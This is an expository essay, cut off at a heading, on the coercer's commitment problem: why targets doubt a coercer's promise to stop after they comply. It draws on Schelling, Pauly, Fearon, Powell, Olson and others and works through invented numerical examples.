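# The Coercer's Commitment Problem after a Target Complies

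## What a coercive threat promises to a target that complies

Coercion is the use of threats to get another party to do what the coercer wants. A government coerces when it threatens to bomb a neighbour unless it gives up a province, and so does a kidnapper who demands a ransom or a library that fines readers for late books. Each also promises, usually without saying so, not to carry out the threat if the target complies.

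The coercer's commitment problem concerns its promise not to carry out the threat if the target complies. Once the target has handed over the money or the territory, the coercer often still has the means of harm and may find it useful to strike anyway or to ask for more. A target that foresees this may refuse at the outset, even if refusal means war or ruin. Both sides then end up worse off than if they had made the deal and kept it. Economists and political scientists call such a failure a commitment problem when it happens because one party will later have reason to break the deal and cannot bind itself now.

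Much of the vocabulary comes from the study of relations between states, above all from *Arms and Influence* (1966) by the American economist Thomas Schelling. Its opening chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", separates coercion from brute force. An army can occupy a province without the government's cooperation, but if it shells the capital to make the government cede the province, it needs the government to decide to give way. The shelling can influence that decision only if ceding the province would end the shelling. Schelling wrote that the prospect of certain death may stun a man but "gives him no choice". Coercion also needs some overlap of interests, because if the victim's pain were the coercer's greatest delight, there would be nothing to bargain about.

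### Threats and the assurance inside them

Coercion includes both deterrence, a threat meant to keep the target from doing something, and compellence, a threat meant to make the target do something or give something up. Schelling proposed the word compellence, for want of a better one, in "The Art of Commitment," the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*.

Whichever kind it is, the threat has two parts. "One more step and I shoot" deters a man only if he also believes "And if you stop I won't." If he expects to be shot either way, he may as well keep walking. Schelling saw the same structure in the amnesties that governments offer to rebels, and in the forgiveness that libraries and tax offices offer to recover overdue books or back taxes. In each case, the authority has to make both the penalty and the offer of forgiveness believable.

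In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) builds a theory around coercive assurance, a pledge not to punish the target once it has met the demands. Any threat with a demand attached implies this pledge even if the coercer never states it, though the target may not believe it. "I'm going to kill you" implies no such pledge because it demands nothing. Pauly gives an example from 2003, when a reporter asked a senior Bush administration official what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq and the official replied, "Take a number." Iran could not tell from this reply what it might do to avoid being next.

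An assurance also differs from a reward. Lifting sanctions after a target complies ends a punishment, although studies of "carrots and sticks" often count it as a carrot. Pauly separates assurances from rewards because a bribe added to a threat does not reassure a target that expects to suffer the threatened harm even after taking the bribe.

### Striking anyway and asking again

A coercer can break its word by carrying out the harm after the target complies (punishment after compliance) or by withholding the harm and then using the same means to demand more (a renewed demand). Schelling's example of a compellent threat includes a promise not to do either: move back a mile and I won't shoot, "and I won't then try again for a second mile."

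Later writers have tended to stress one promise or the other. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, describe a target that asks how likely the coercer is to follow through if it resists, and how likely the coercer is to refrain from further demands if it complies. On the podcast Trending Globally, Pauly described the second question as whether the target will suffer punishment even if it complies. A target has reason to ask about both further demands and punishment, and the answers can differ. A blackmailer who lives off one victim has reason to keep demanding money without ruining him, while an invader that uses talks to cover its mobilisation may attack a compliant target without making another demand.

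The difference in emphasis accompanies a disagreement over what to call a commitment problem. Pauly treats coercive assurance as a special type, distinct from what he calls traditional commitment problems, in which the concession itself changes the relationship and so invites new demands. Czechoslovakia gave up its border fortifications along with the Sudetenland in 1938, which left it weaker against Germany's next move. After Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, its sugar industry came to depend on American buyers, and Washington used that dependence in the renewal talks to obtain exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. In such cases the target fears what conceding will lead to later, whereas Pauly is concerned with the more immediate fear that the pain will come whatever the target does.

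Cebul and colleagues instead treat the worry about future demands as the general problem of assurance, and a concession that shifts the balance of power as an especially stark instance of it. A coercer that is already much stronger can demand more even if the first concession had no military value. The labels matter little as long as punishment despite compliance is kept distinct from further demands, because a measure that prevents one may not prevent the other. A kidnapper who returns a hostage alive has kept his promise not to kill, but he may still take the hostage's brother later.

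A government under sanctions has to consider whether the coercer will lift them at all once it complies, and whether the coercer will reimpose them years later. Pauly treats the first concern as more urgent. A government that doubts only the distant future may still make a deal, but long-run guarantees are worthless to one that doubts it will get relief in the first place. He adds that weak states facing strong ones have to think about survival before they plan for later prosperity.

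### The coercer's second choice

Pauly uses two decision trees to show what a theory of threats misses when it leaves out the assurance. In the simpler tree, the coercer first chooses whether to make a threat. If it does, the target concedes or defies. If the target defies, the coercer either carries out the threat or backs down. If the target concedes, the tree ends in peace.

His second tree adds one choice: after the target concedes, the coercer can punish or withhold punishment, just as it can after defiance. The target knows this when it chooses, so its decision depends on what it expects the coercer to do in each case.

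Many theorists had left out the coercer's choice whether to punish a target that complies, because punishment also hurts the coercer, which seems to gain nothing from it once it has what it wanted. On that reasoning, the coercer has no motive to break its promise, and only doubts about the threat can explain a refusal. Pauly answers that some coercers do gain from punishing a target that has complied, and that others lose control over whether the punishment happens. If he is right, an analyst cannot assume the assurance is equally credible in every case and explain success or failure by the threat alone.

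### When compliance pays

The target's choice on the longer tree reduces to a short piece of arithmetic. Let D be the value to the target of what the coercer demands, and H the harm that the coercer threatens, in the same units. Let p be the chance that the harm comes if the target refuses, and q the chance that it comes if the target complies. Refusal costs the target pH on average. Compliance costs it D for certain, plus qH on average. So the target gains by complying only if D + qH is less than pH, or

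D < (p − q)H.

Suppose, for illustration, that H = 100, p = 0.9 and D = 30. The target's expected loss is then 90 if it refuses and 30 + 100q if it complies. The expected loss from complying is 50 if q is 0.2 and 100 if q is 0.7. The two losses are equal at q = 0.6, so the target does better by complying only if q is lower than that.

The formula assumes that the harm is the same size whether or not the target complies, that a target which refuses keeps the thing in dispute, and that the target cares only about averages. A state that expects to lose the province in the war anyway gains less by refusing, and would comply at a higher q. Even when these assumptions fail, the threat's incentive to comply depends on the difference between p and q, not on p alone.

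A certain and terrible threat can therefore fail. When q equals p, the right-hand side is zero, so yielding is not worthwhile however small the demand or large the harm. Schelling had seen this at home when he would hint to one child that he might get angry, and another would spoil the effect by remarking, "Daddy's mad already." Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, applies the reasoning to criminal law. Where one murder already carries the death penalty, a second adds almost nothing to the murderer's expected punishment, so the law has little left with which to deter it.

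The chapter's example from computer crime is closer to an ordinary ransom. In May 2017 hackers linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that encrypted the files on some 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each machine. The sum was modest, but victims had little reason to think that paying would bring their files back, and the hackers made little effort to restore them. After a week about three hundred victims had paid. That is consistent with a q close to p but does not prove it, since owners with a backup or nothing of value on the machine had little to lose (a low H) and would have declined to pay anyway.

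With the same invented numbers, raising p from 0.9 to 1 adds 10 to the largest demand the target would meet, while lowering q from 0.6 to 0.1 adds 50. A coercer whose threat everyone already believes therefore gains more by lowering q. It has almost nothing to gain from making the threat more believable, and trying to may leave it worse off, because steps that raise p can also raise q. Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma.

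### The concession gamble

The inequality also implies that even a small gap between p and q can be enough if H is very large, which helps coercers. The following figures, again invented, vary only the threatened harm, with p fixed at 0.9 and D at 30.

| Threatened harm (H) | Compliance pays if q is below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 |

In the last row, complying is better for the target on average, even if it thinks the coercer will probably strike afterwards. Pauly calls this kind of decision the concession gamble. No strong state can make a perfectly credible promise never to hurt a weaker one, but weaker states sometimes give in, partly because the consequences they face are so severe. He distinguishes the gamble from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people take more risks when they see themselves as losing. The gamble doesn't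 require that bias, because even a target that estimates every probability correctly will accept an unreliable promise if the alternative is bad enough.

A coercer can rely on this only to a limited extent. The table raises H and holds q fixed, but in practice the power that makes a larger harm possible may also leave the coercer freer to break its word. Cebul and colleagues expect relative power to strengthen threats and weaken assurances, but do not claim that either effect is generally stronger. If the target is sure that the harm will come whether or not it complies, the gap disappears and a more severe threat no longer helps. Pauly therefore holds that some assurance is always necessary, however frightening the threat.

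Renewed demands affect the other side of the inequality, because D has to include everything the target expects to hand over before the coercer stops. If H = 100 and p = 0.9, as before, and the coercer will return twice with the same demand of 30, the three payments total 90, which equals the expected harm from refusing at the start. Compliance then gains the target nothing even if q is zero, and any chance of punishment after compliance makes refusal the better choice. A target that considers each demand alone will pay every time, because 30 is less than 90, and may well keep paying long after the total has passed the harm it was trying to avoid.

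### Why compellence needs more assurance than deterrence

The inequality also applies to deterrence, where a threat can fail if the target doesn't believe the promise attached to it. Schelling noted that an enemy who expects an attack whatever it does has all the more reason to strike first. But a deterrer can usually make its promise believable more easily. As long as the target stays behind the line and nobody shoots, it can see the deterrer keeping its promise every day without having to give anything up. A compelled target has to comply before it can see whether the coercer will keep its promise. Schelling thought little besides a long record of kept promises could show the target in advance how the coercer would behave.

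Compellence tends to involve harm that has already begun, such as a blockade or a bombing campaign that continues until the target acts. A driver can stop another car from passing by parking across the road and leaving the other driver to decide whether to collide, but to make a parked car move, he has to drive at it. Once the harm has begun, the coercer has to promise to stop it, which Pauly considers harder to believe than a promise to go on doing nothing. If compliance takes months, the coercer also needs to be able to resume the harm in case the target backslides, and that ability gives the target reason to doubt the promise.

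The extent of the demand can also be unclear. "Stop where you are" needs no explanation, but "Go back" does not specify how far. Schelling imagined a Western force sent to relieve Budapest in 1956. If the Soviets had given way there, the demand might have grown to cover all of Hungary, and then perhaps more. A target in that position cannot easily tell a new demand from the unfinished part of the old one. The coercer may not know either, because its leaders meet surprises during a campaign and are tempted to revise their aims.

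The commitment problem is harder to solve when the coercer can hide its weapon or quickly rebuild it. The target then cannot confirm that the danger has gone, so q stays high, and the coercer can easily make a second demand. A coercer with open-ended aims, which more resources or control would always serve, makes more of these later demands because no concession removes its reason to ask again. Some writers on AI safety expect future AI systems to have such aims.

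## Why a coercer may strike or ask again after compliance

A target rarely knows in advance how often a coercer will come back. Suppose the coercer demands D, each payment brings another demand of the same size with probability r, and a target that starts paying keeps paying. The target pays D once for certain, again with probability r, a third time with probability r², and so on. Its expected total payment is D(1 + r + r² + …) = D/(1 − r). The figures below use an invented demand of 30.

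| Chance of another demand (r) | Average number of payments | Expected cost of always paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 60 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 90 |
| 4/5 | 5 | 150 |
| 9/10 | 10 | 300 |

If the target would lose 90 on average by refusing, it should refuse once r passes two thirds. Complying once to gain time and then refusing has the same threshold, because the expected loss of 30 + 90r is less than 90 only when r is below two thirds. A target that should refuse the second demand should therefore have refused the first. A target that cares less about later losses, or expects help to arrive in the meantime, can accept a somewhat higher r.

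The formula also gives the largest demand that the target will meet, 90(1 − r). At r = 0.8 this is 18, and since the target then meets the demand five times on average, the coercer still collects 90 in total. A coercer that the target doesn't trust to stop can therefore gain as much as one it fully trusts, provided it asks for less each time. Coercion fails when the coercer asks for 30 anyway, perhaps because it can't divide what it wants or doesn't realise how little the target trusts it.

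This arithmetic keeps the cost of refusal at 90 no matter how often the target has complied. That may be roughly right for modest sums of money, but a target that hands over land or weapons may face a higher cost of refusal next time.

### When a concession weakens the target

War destroys things that both sides want, so some division of the whole should leave each side better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave three possible reasons why states fail to agree on such a division. Each side may have private information about its own strength and a motive to exaggerate it, the thing in dispute may be hard to divide, or the parties may be unable to bind themselves to keep a deal. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argues that disputes over things that are hard to divide are commitment problems too, because an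 agreement that both sides prefer to war still exists but neither can rely on the other to honour it.

Powell uses the 1930s to show that better information does not solve a commitment problem. British leaders were unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went, and they made concessions partly in the hope that the next one would satisfy him. War came as their uncertainty shrank. A few days before it began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

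A concession can break a bargain that both sides want. In an invented example, a target holds something worth 100, and a coercer threatens war for it. War would destroy 20, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. In Powell's notation, war is worth p(1 − d) of the prize to a side that wins with probability p when fighting destroys a fraction d of it. Here that is half of 80, or 40 for each side, so both sides prefer any settlement that leaves the target with between 40 and 60 to war.

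Suppose the coercer and the target agree that the target will keep 50. The half it gives up contains the hills that protect its capital, so its chance of winning a later war drops from one in two to one in eight, and its war value from 40 to 10. The coercer can now demand 90. A target that foresees this will fight today, because it expects 40 from fighting and would end up with only 10 after conceding. The coercer gets 40 from the war when it could have had 50 from the deal.

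Even skilful bargaining after the concession would not help the target enough. The coercer's war value has risen to 70, so it will never settle for less, and the target could keep at most 30, which is below its war value of 40 before conceding. The bargain fails because conceding lowers the target's war value by 30, while peace saves only 20. It could work if the coercer gave the target 30 at the outset in a form that the target would keep whatever happened later.

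Powell finds the same mechanism in wars that a declining state starts before its rival grows too strong, in surprise attacks where striking first brings a large advantage, and in bargaining over things that bring power. In each case, a large and rapid shift in power breaks the bargain. Such a shift can also come from outside the bargain, for example from a rival's faster economic growth.

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) studies shifts in bargaining power that the concessions themselves cause, and finds that they need not lead to war. In his model, one state (the coercer here) announces a division of territory each year, and the other accepts it or fights. War eliminates the loser, and each side's odds of winning depend on how much land it held the year before.

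These numbers, again invented, fit his model. Holding all the land for one year is worth 1, and each later year counts for nine tenths of the year before, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. A side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, and war subtracts 2 from the target's total. A target with half the land expects 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 from fighting. If it instead gives up 2 per cent of all the land, it gets 0.48 this year, and next year it can still fight and expect 4.8 − 2 = 2.8, which is worth 2.52 today. The total is again 3, so the target does no worse by yielding.

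The coercer can do the same every year. After fifteen years the target holds a fifth of the land. Fighting is then worth nothing to it (0.2 × 10 − 2), so it gives up the rest without a war. Schelling called this "salami tactics". The target knows throughout that the coercer will demand more, but it yields because each demand is small enough that giving in leaves it no worse off than fighting.

A series of small demands for land does not always eliminate the target. Fearon shows that if extra land adds only a little to a state's chance of winning a war, the concessions lead towards a stable and roughly equal division, where the target would gain no more by fighting than by keeping its share permanently. If land adds a great deal, the larger state takes all or nearly all of the smaller one's land. Each demand is also smaller when the two sides care more about the future, because the target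 then gives more weight to the later effects of each loss.

Fearon's peaceful result depends on the coercer being able to cut slices as thin as it likes, and on the odds of war changing smoothly as land changes hands. A river or a mountain range can violate the second condition. Suppose the 2 per cent in the example includes the only river crossing, and losing it cuts the target's chance of winning from a half to three tenths. Yielding is now worth 0.48 + 0.9 × (3 − 2) = 1.38, compared with 3 for fighting, so the target will fight for land it would have given up if the crossing had been elsewhere.

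War also requires a coercer that would rather fight than stop at the river. Fearon expects this when one side is much stronger than its share of territory reflects. Otherwise the river can become a lasting border. His model also assumes that both sides know the exact odds of winning. A real coercer that slightly overestimated its strength would ask for one slice of territory too many and cause a war.

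### Extortion after the victim has invested

In ordinary corruption, the counterpart to the upfront payment that could save Powell's bargain is a low first price. *The Economics of Repeated Extortion* (Choi and Thum 1998) models an official who sells licences to open a business and can later demand more money to renew them, but cannot commit to a renewal price in advance.

Suppose opening a business costs its owner 20, which he cannot recover if he closes it, and the business earns 50 in each of two periods. These figures are invented and ignore interest. The owner is the least profitable entrant the official wants to attract. The official sets the price of the first licence, and the owner decides whether to invest. The official then sets the renewal price, and the owner pays it or closes down.

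In the second period, the 20 the owner has already spent no longer affects his choice. He will pay anything up to 50 to stay open, so the official asks for 50. The owner foresees that he will keep nothing from that period, so he enters only if the first licence costs no more than 30, which leaves him 20 to recover his investment. The official therefore asks for 30 and then 50, and the difference between the two demands equals the sunk investment.

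An official who could make a binding promise might have charged 40 each time, also 80 in total, and the same owners would have opened businesses. Being unable to promise changes when the official is paid but not the total, which matches the earlier arithmetic in which an untrusted coercer collected just as much by lowering its price. The equivalence fails if the sunk investment is so large that the first price would have to be negative. The official would then have to pay people to invest, and unless he could check that they had done so, they would take the money and disappear. In that case he charges nothing at first and too few businesses open.

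Victims can also change what they own. Choi and Thum let owners choose a "fly-by-night" strategy, which requires no sunk investment but has a running cost in every period. If that cost is 15, two periods cost 30, which is more than investing 20 once. But an owner who earns 50 a period can pay 30 for the first licence and 15 in running costs, keep 5, and close before the official comes back to ask for 50. Owners who earn up to 55 would do better this way than by investing.

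The official now cannot settle on a predictable renewal price. If owners knew he would ask for the high price, those near the margin would avoid investing. If they knew he would ask for a lower price, which businesses with running costs could also afford, the same owners would do better to invest. The only outcome that nobody wants to depart from is one in which he chooses unpredictably between the two prices.

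With these costs, the official asks for the high renewal price two-thirds of the time and the low price otherwise. For an owner at the margin, investing costs 5 more in the first period than paying running costs does. It saves him 15 later only if the renewal price is low, because the high price leaves him with nothing either way. A one-in-three chance of saving 15 is worth 5, so he is indifferent between investing and paying running costs. Fewer businesses open than before, and some of them use the wasteful method. Choi and Thum conclude that arbitrary demands are inherent in extortion and that a government cannot remove them separately, for example by making bribes more transparent.

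Their real example is the Gulf Oil Corporation, an American company that had invested $200 million in South Korea by 1966. That year the ruling party asked it for $1 million towards an election campaign, and four years later it asked for $10 million. This fits the model, in which the coercer raises its demands on a victim that can no longer take its money out, but one company's history is not enough to show that the party set the first demand low on purpose.

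A corrupt official who may soon lose his post also has less reason to keep his first demand low, because someone else may collect the next one. If his successor will be just as corrupt, fewer businesses open, so moving officials around to fight corruption can make matters worse. But if an honest government might replace him, owners are more willing to invest now because they hope the extortion will end.

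Choi and Thum apply the same reasoning to gangs that collect protection money and to governments that might seize foreign companies' assets. They expect businesses under such threats to avoid large sunk investments. A shopkeeper can choose to own little that he cannot carry away. A state threatened by a neighbour lacks that option because it cannot move its territory out of reach.

### Why harm can follow compliance

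In all these models, the coercer makes further demands because it gains from them, and a target that keeps complying avoids the threatened harm. Punishment after compliance has other causes. Pauly attributes it partly to coercers who were never sincere and partly to sincere ones who have other unmet demands or lose control of the decision to punish.

An insincere coercer may use demands to cover preparations for a war it has already chosen. Japan kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States in 1941 after Tokyo had decided to fight. Such talks help preserve surprise and let the attacker later blame the other side for being unreasonable. A coercer may also see an advantage in hurting a target that has given in, because doing so weakens a rival or warns others. In 1975 Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez* and its crew of forty. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger argued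 for air strikes even after the crew's release, because he wanted to warn others against taking hostages.

Other punishments follow because the target met only some of the coercer's demands. Suppose sanctions cost a government 100, and the coercer wants it both to give up a weapons programme and to end human rights abuses. If all the sanctions depend on both demands, giving up the weapons programme alone saves the government nothing. For that concession, the chance of harm after compliance (q) equals the chance of harm after refusal (p). If the coercer instead ties sanctions worth 50 to each demand, the same concession saves the government 50.

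Pauly calls demands "entangled" when they share one punishment. He expects this to be common, because states mostly threaten rivals they have several quarrels with, and because interest groups at home don't want their own demand dropped from the list. New disputes can also entangle an old deal. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in exchange for five American detainees. Iran released them in September, and the money went to an account in Qatar. Before Iran had used any of it, Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and Washington had Qatar freeze the money again.

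If a coercer builds a coalition, some members may keep punishing the target after the coercer stops. Sanctions hurt more when other governments join them, and a leader may need a legislature's backing to impose them. The target must also satisfy each ally that can punish it independently. An ally that wants less than the coercer will accept the coercer's deal, and may make it more reliable because the ally can keep to it if the coercer does not. An ally that wants more can undermine the deal by continuing to punish the target. In 2017 the US Congress limited the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia for interfering in the 2016 election, so the president alone could no longer promise relief.

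Pauly's older example is the surrender of Fort William Henry in 1757. The French general Montcalm agreed to let the British garrison withdraw. France's Native allies had travelled hundreds of miles with plunder as their only pay, and they regarded the terms as a betrayal. Some attacked the retreating column, causing dozens of casualties. The French had not planned the killings, but British leaders later used them to justify vicious reprisals.

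A concession can also reveal information that changes what the coercer wants. A government that gives up a secret weapons programme has to admit that it had one, and perhaps how far it had got. The coercer may then decide that its first demand was too small, or become so angry at the deception that it gives up on bargaining. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls the target's problem the "cheater's dilemma", since coming clean can make the coercer more suspicious that something remains hidden. Even a sincere coercer cannot rule out reacting this way, because it doesn't yet know what it will learn.

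Several of these causes produce the assurance dilemma, in which a more believable threat makes the promise to stop less believable. Massing troops on a border shows resolve, but it is also what a state would do before an invasion. Coalitions make punishment more severe but also harder to call off. A coercer can't solve this problem by giving up its means of harm, because it would lose the threat as well.

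The trade-off explains punishment after disclosure less well, because a coercer can be angry at what it learns however mild its threat was. Cebul and colleagues also doubt that making a threat more credible must always make the promise less credible. In the "credibility paradox" that Max Abrahms described in 2013, terrorists' violence makes their threats believable, but governments infer from these extreme methods that the terrorists' aims are extreme too, and so do not believe any promise to stop. Cebul and colleagues think this account does not let the credibility of threats and promises vary separately, whereas a record of keeping past bargains can strengthen the promise without weakening the threat.

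### Why weak targets refuse strong coercers

Weak states sometimes defy much stronger ones, perhaps because power makes a coercer's promises less credible. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) gives a different explanation, based on reputation. A target that yields may look weak and invite further demands, so it stands to lose more than what it hands over. A coercer that recognises this loss can offset it by asking for less or giving something in return, so that even a target that cares about its reputation will yield. Sechser argues that strong coercers tend to underestimate the loss and so compensate the target too little.

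His example is the Soviet campaign against Finland in 1939, which Sechser's later chapter *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes in more detail. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack through Finland. He demanded a naval base at Hankö, a new border on the Karelian isthmus and islands in the Gulf of Finland. His negotiators pointed to islands on a map and asked whether Finland would give them up, but the Finns refused. Stalin had several chances to accept Finnish counteroffers but conceded little. The Soviet army invaded on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had first demanded, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers had died.

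The same case also supports a different explanation. In the later chapter, Sechser models a coercer that has to guess how much the target will concede. A stronger coercer makes larger and riskier demands, so it may fail more often even though its threats are more frightening. Stalin demanded too much because he believed the Finns would not dare to resist. On this account, the war came from that misjudgment, and the Finns need not have been thinking about their reputation or about whether Stalin would stop.

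Cebul and colleagues accept that targets fear future demands but reject Sechser's account, in which a target refuses in order to build a reputation for toughness and so make another demand less likely. They argue that the target refuses because it expects intolerable demands to follow whether or not it yields. Yielding therefore gains it nothing, and it may as well keep what it has for as long as possible.

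Their explanation is simpler, but the expectation of more demands is not enough to make a losing war worthwhile. The target in Fearon's slicing model yields even though it is certain that more demands will come. Refusal makes sense if the target expects to suffer the harm anyway, or if the concession would leave it much weaker. It can also make sense if the coercer will not keep its demands small enough that the target prefers yielding to fighting. Sechser's explanation relies on reputation, but a government that expects defeat to end its independence will have little use for a reputation afterwards, so reputation can only explain defiance by targets that expect to survive the war.

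Broad patterns in the record do not settle whether targets resist to protect their reputations or because they doubt that the demands will stop. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018) finds that, in more than 200 coercive threats, coercers succeeded more often when something limited their ability to make new challenges later. Either explanation fits, because a target facing such a coercer has less need of a tough reputation and more reason to believe that the demands will stop. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, found that targets of economic sanctions concede less when they expect frequent conflict with the state imposing them, which also fits either explanation.

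Cases in which the coercer offers compensation would better show whether targets resist because of reputation or because they don't believe the coercer's promise. A large enough payment should overcome concerns about reputation. It should have little effect on a target that doesn't believe the promise, because the coercer could later take the money back.

A target with more than one enemy also faces a different choice. Fighting one enemy can deter later challengers, but it uses up the resources needed to fight them. Machiavelli warned that people who yield to a threat to avoid war often get the war anyway, but he limited this warning to those with a single enemy. He thought someone with several enemies would be wiser to give some possessions to one of them. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) models this exception.

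Treisman starts from economists' earlier work on a chain store facing rivals in one town after another. If the rivals don't know how tough the store is, even a weak store can gain by fighting the first of them, because the others may then stay away. Treisman adds that each fight leaves the fighter weaker. Suppose an empire collects a tax of 15 from each of two provinces, one northern and one southern, and suppressing a revolt costs it 10. Only a strong empire can recover the tax by force, and the provinces don't know whether theirs is strong or weak. After one war, even a strong empire can recover only half the tax from the next rebel.

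When the north revolts, a strong empire can fight and gain 5. Recovering 7.5 from the south would then cost it 10, so it would not fight again. The south can therefore safely revolt too, and the empire ends up with 5. If the empire lets the north go instead, it keeps its full strength and would gain by fighting the south. If the south thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the empire is strong, and a war would cost the south 10 on top of the tax, then revolting costs it 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 on average. The tax is only 15, so the south pays it and the empire ends up with 15. Letting the north go does not reveal weakness, because a strong empire would do the same.

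This result depends on how much fighting weakens the fighter. If a war uses few resources, or if conquest brings in more than the war uses, the case for giving way disappears. Treisman argues that selective concessions slowed the break-up of the British Empire, and that Spain under Philip IV hastened its own decline by fighting for its reputation regardless of the losses. The cases illustrate his argument more than they test it, since the two empires differed in many other ways.

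Treisman argues that a target can have reason to concede without believing the challenger's promise to stop. Even if the challenger's long-run aims are unlimited, yielding to a limited demand today may leave the target stronger against other challengers and may let it survive longer than fighting at once would. But he holds that yielding is never rational when the challenger would use the concession to destroy the target in a single round. The argument also assumes that conceding weakens the target less than fighting would. That assumption fails when the target must give up its border defences or weapons, because the concession leaves it weaker against the next challenger.

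## How a promise to stop can be made believable, and when a hidden weapon prevents it

In Treisman's account, targets give way without trusting the challenger, mostly to save their strength for other enemies. A target with a single enemy needs some reason to expect that the harm will stop. Once the coercer has what it demanded, it will keep its promise only if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. A device that makes the promise believable therefore has to increase that loss, reduce the gain, or take the decision away from the coercer.

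### A reputation for restraint

Power makes a coercer's threats more believable but its promises less so. Cebul and colleagues therefore argue that a strong coercer that wants both to be believed has to rely on a reputation for restraint, meaning a record of leaving alone those who met its earlier demands.

Such a record gives the coercer a reason to keep its promise only if it expects more targets. Suppose it collects 30 from each target that trusts it and can gain another 20 by cheating one of them, after which nobody will pay it again. If s is the chance that another target follows each one, its expected income from later targets is 30s/(1 − s). It does better by keeping the promise if this income is more than 20, which requires s to be above 0.4. If later targets would hear of the cheating only one time in four, s has to be above about 0.73.

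Secrecy makes it harder for a coercer to build a reputation for keeping promises. People who pay blackmailers rarely tell others, and a government that yields in private talks may keep quiet too. Ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and sell back access, can earn a reputation for restoring files, but that does not show a victim whether they have deleted the data they copied.

Later targets must also judge whether an earlier case resembles their own. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* reports that targets consider a coercer's record of broken promises but that other assurances can outweigh it. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, four years after American and British air power helped topple Libya's Muammar Qaddafi, who had given up his own programme in 2003.

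### Stationary and roving bandits

A coercer may also hold back because it depends on the target for income. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, took this idea from an account of Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China who taxed his territory heavily and continuously but used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits.

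The American economist Olson explained this by the difference between a roving bandit and a stationary one. The roving bandit takes everything because he will not be there to profit from what he leaves behind. The stationary bandit collects more in the long run if he lets his subjects keep enough to make work and saving worthwhile, and if he stops others from robbing them. Olson called this stake in the territory's output an encompassing interest. He compared such a ruler to a rancher who waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk.

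A larger stake produces more restraint. If a ruler's tax rate brings him a third of the national income, he will raise taxes until the last dollar he collects costs the country three dollars, because his own share of that loss is one dollar. Olson contrasted him with a democratic majority that collects the same share in taxes and also earns a third of the national income in the market. The same last dollar of tax would cost the majority one dollar in revenue and another in earnings, so it would stop sooner. By the same reasoning, a coercer that trades with its target or has invested there should press it less hard than one that only collects tribute.

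An encompassing interest protects the target from ruin, but it also gives the coercer a reason to keep making demands. Olson's autocrat still takes as much as he can over time. Such an interest therefore makes punishment after compliance less likely, but makes renewed demands almost certain.

Whether the promise is believable also depends on how long the coercer expects to stay. Suppose an orchard is worth 100 and brings a ruler 10 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, he gains more by seizing it than by taxing it if he expects to rule for less than ten years. Olson concluded that a ruler with no reason to care about the future becomes a roving bandit again, and that subjects could therefore sincerely say "long live the king."

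Subjects cannot observe the ruler's time horizon, and it can shorten suddenly if his hold on power weakens. He would like to promise never to confiscate property, because people who believed him would invest more and he could tax the proceeds. But an autocrat can by definition overrule any judge, so nobody can enforce the promise against him. Schelling made a related point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) about the legal right of companies to be sued. A company that could not be sued would have trouble borrowing, because it could not bind itself to repay.

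Olson uses England after 1689 as an example of rulers who did become bound. None of the groups that had defeated the Stuart kings was strong enough to dominate the others, so each preferred a Parliament that included them all, an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights. Property and contracts became relatively secure because no single group could set the rules aside. This suggests that a promise to stop is most reliable when others have enough power to enforce it. A target facing a much stronger coercer cannot arrange this alone.

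In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that much of Olson's argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which is a poor description of Stalin or Mao. Olson did allow that autocrats spend heavily on armies, prestige and larger domains, but a ruler who does so still wants revenue. A ruler who wants to remake a society or destroy a class of people may accept the lost revenue, and then his stake in the society's output restrains him very little.

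### Hostages and secrets

In the same 1960 book, Schelling described a kidnapper who wants to let his prisoner go but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have no reason to keep quiet. Because the prisoner, rather than the kidnapper, cannot make a believable promise, the kidnapper may kill him even though both would prefer his release.

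Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to give the kidnapper a way to blackmail him. The prisoner can confess to an act that would ruin him if it became known or, if he has never committed one, do so in front of the kidnapper. Each can then expose the other, so the prisoner has reason to stay silent after his release.

A coercer can bind itself in the same way by giving the target a hostage, such as a relative who will live at the target's court or evidence of the coercer's own crimes. The target can then harm the relative or release the evidence if the coercer breaks its promise. If breaking the promise would bring the coercer 20, the hostage must be worth more than 20 to it. The hostage should also be worth little to the target, because a target that gains by keeping or harming it may do so even if the coercer honors its promise. Schelling's prisoner takes this risk, since the kidnapper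 can use the confession to blackmail him.

Powers of similar strength hold each other hostage without exchanging anything, because each can punish the other for cheating. Pauly therefore expects threats between them to be more reassuring than threats by the strong against the weak. A much stronger state rarely has anything to hand over whose loss would hurt it enough to make it keep its promise, and it could often take the hostage back by force.

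### Payment in stages

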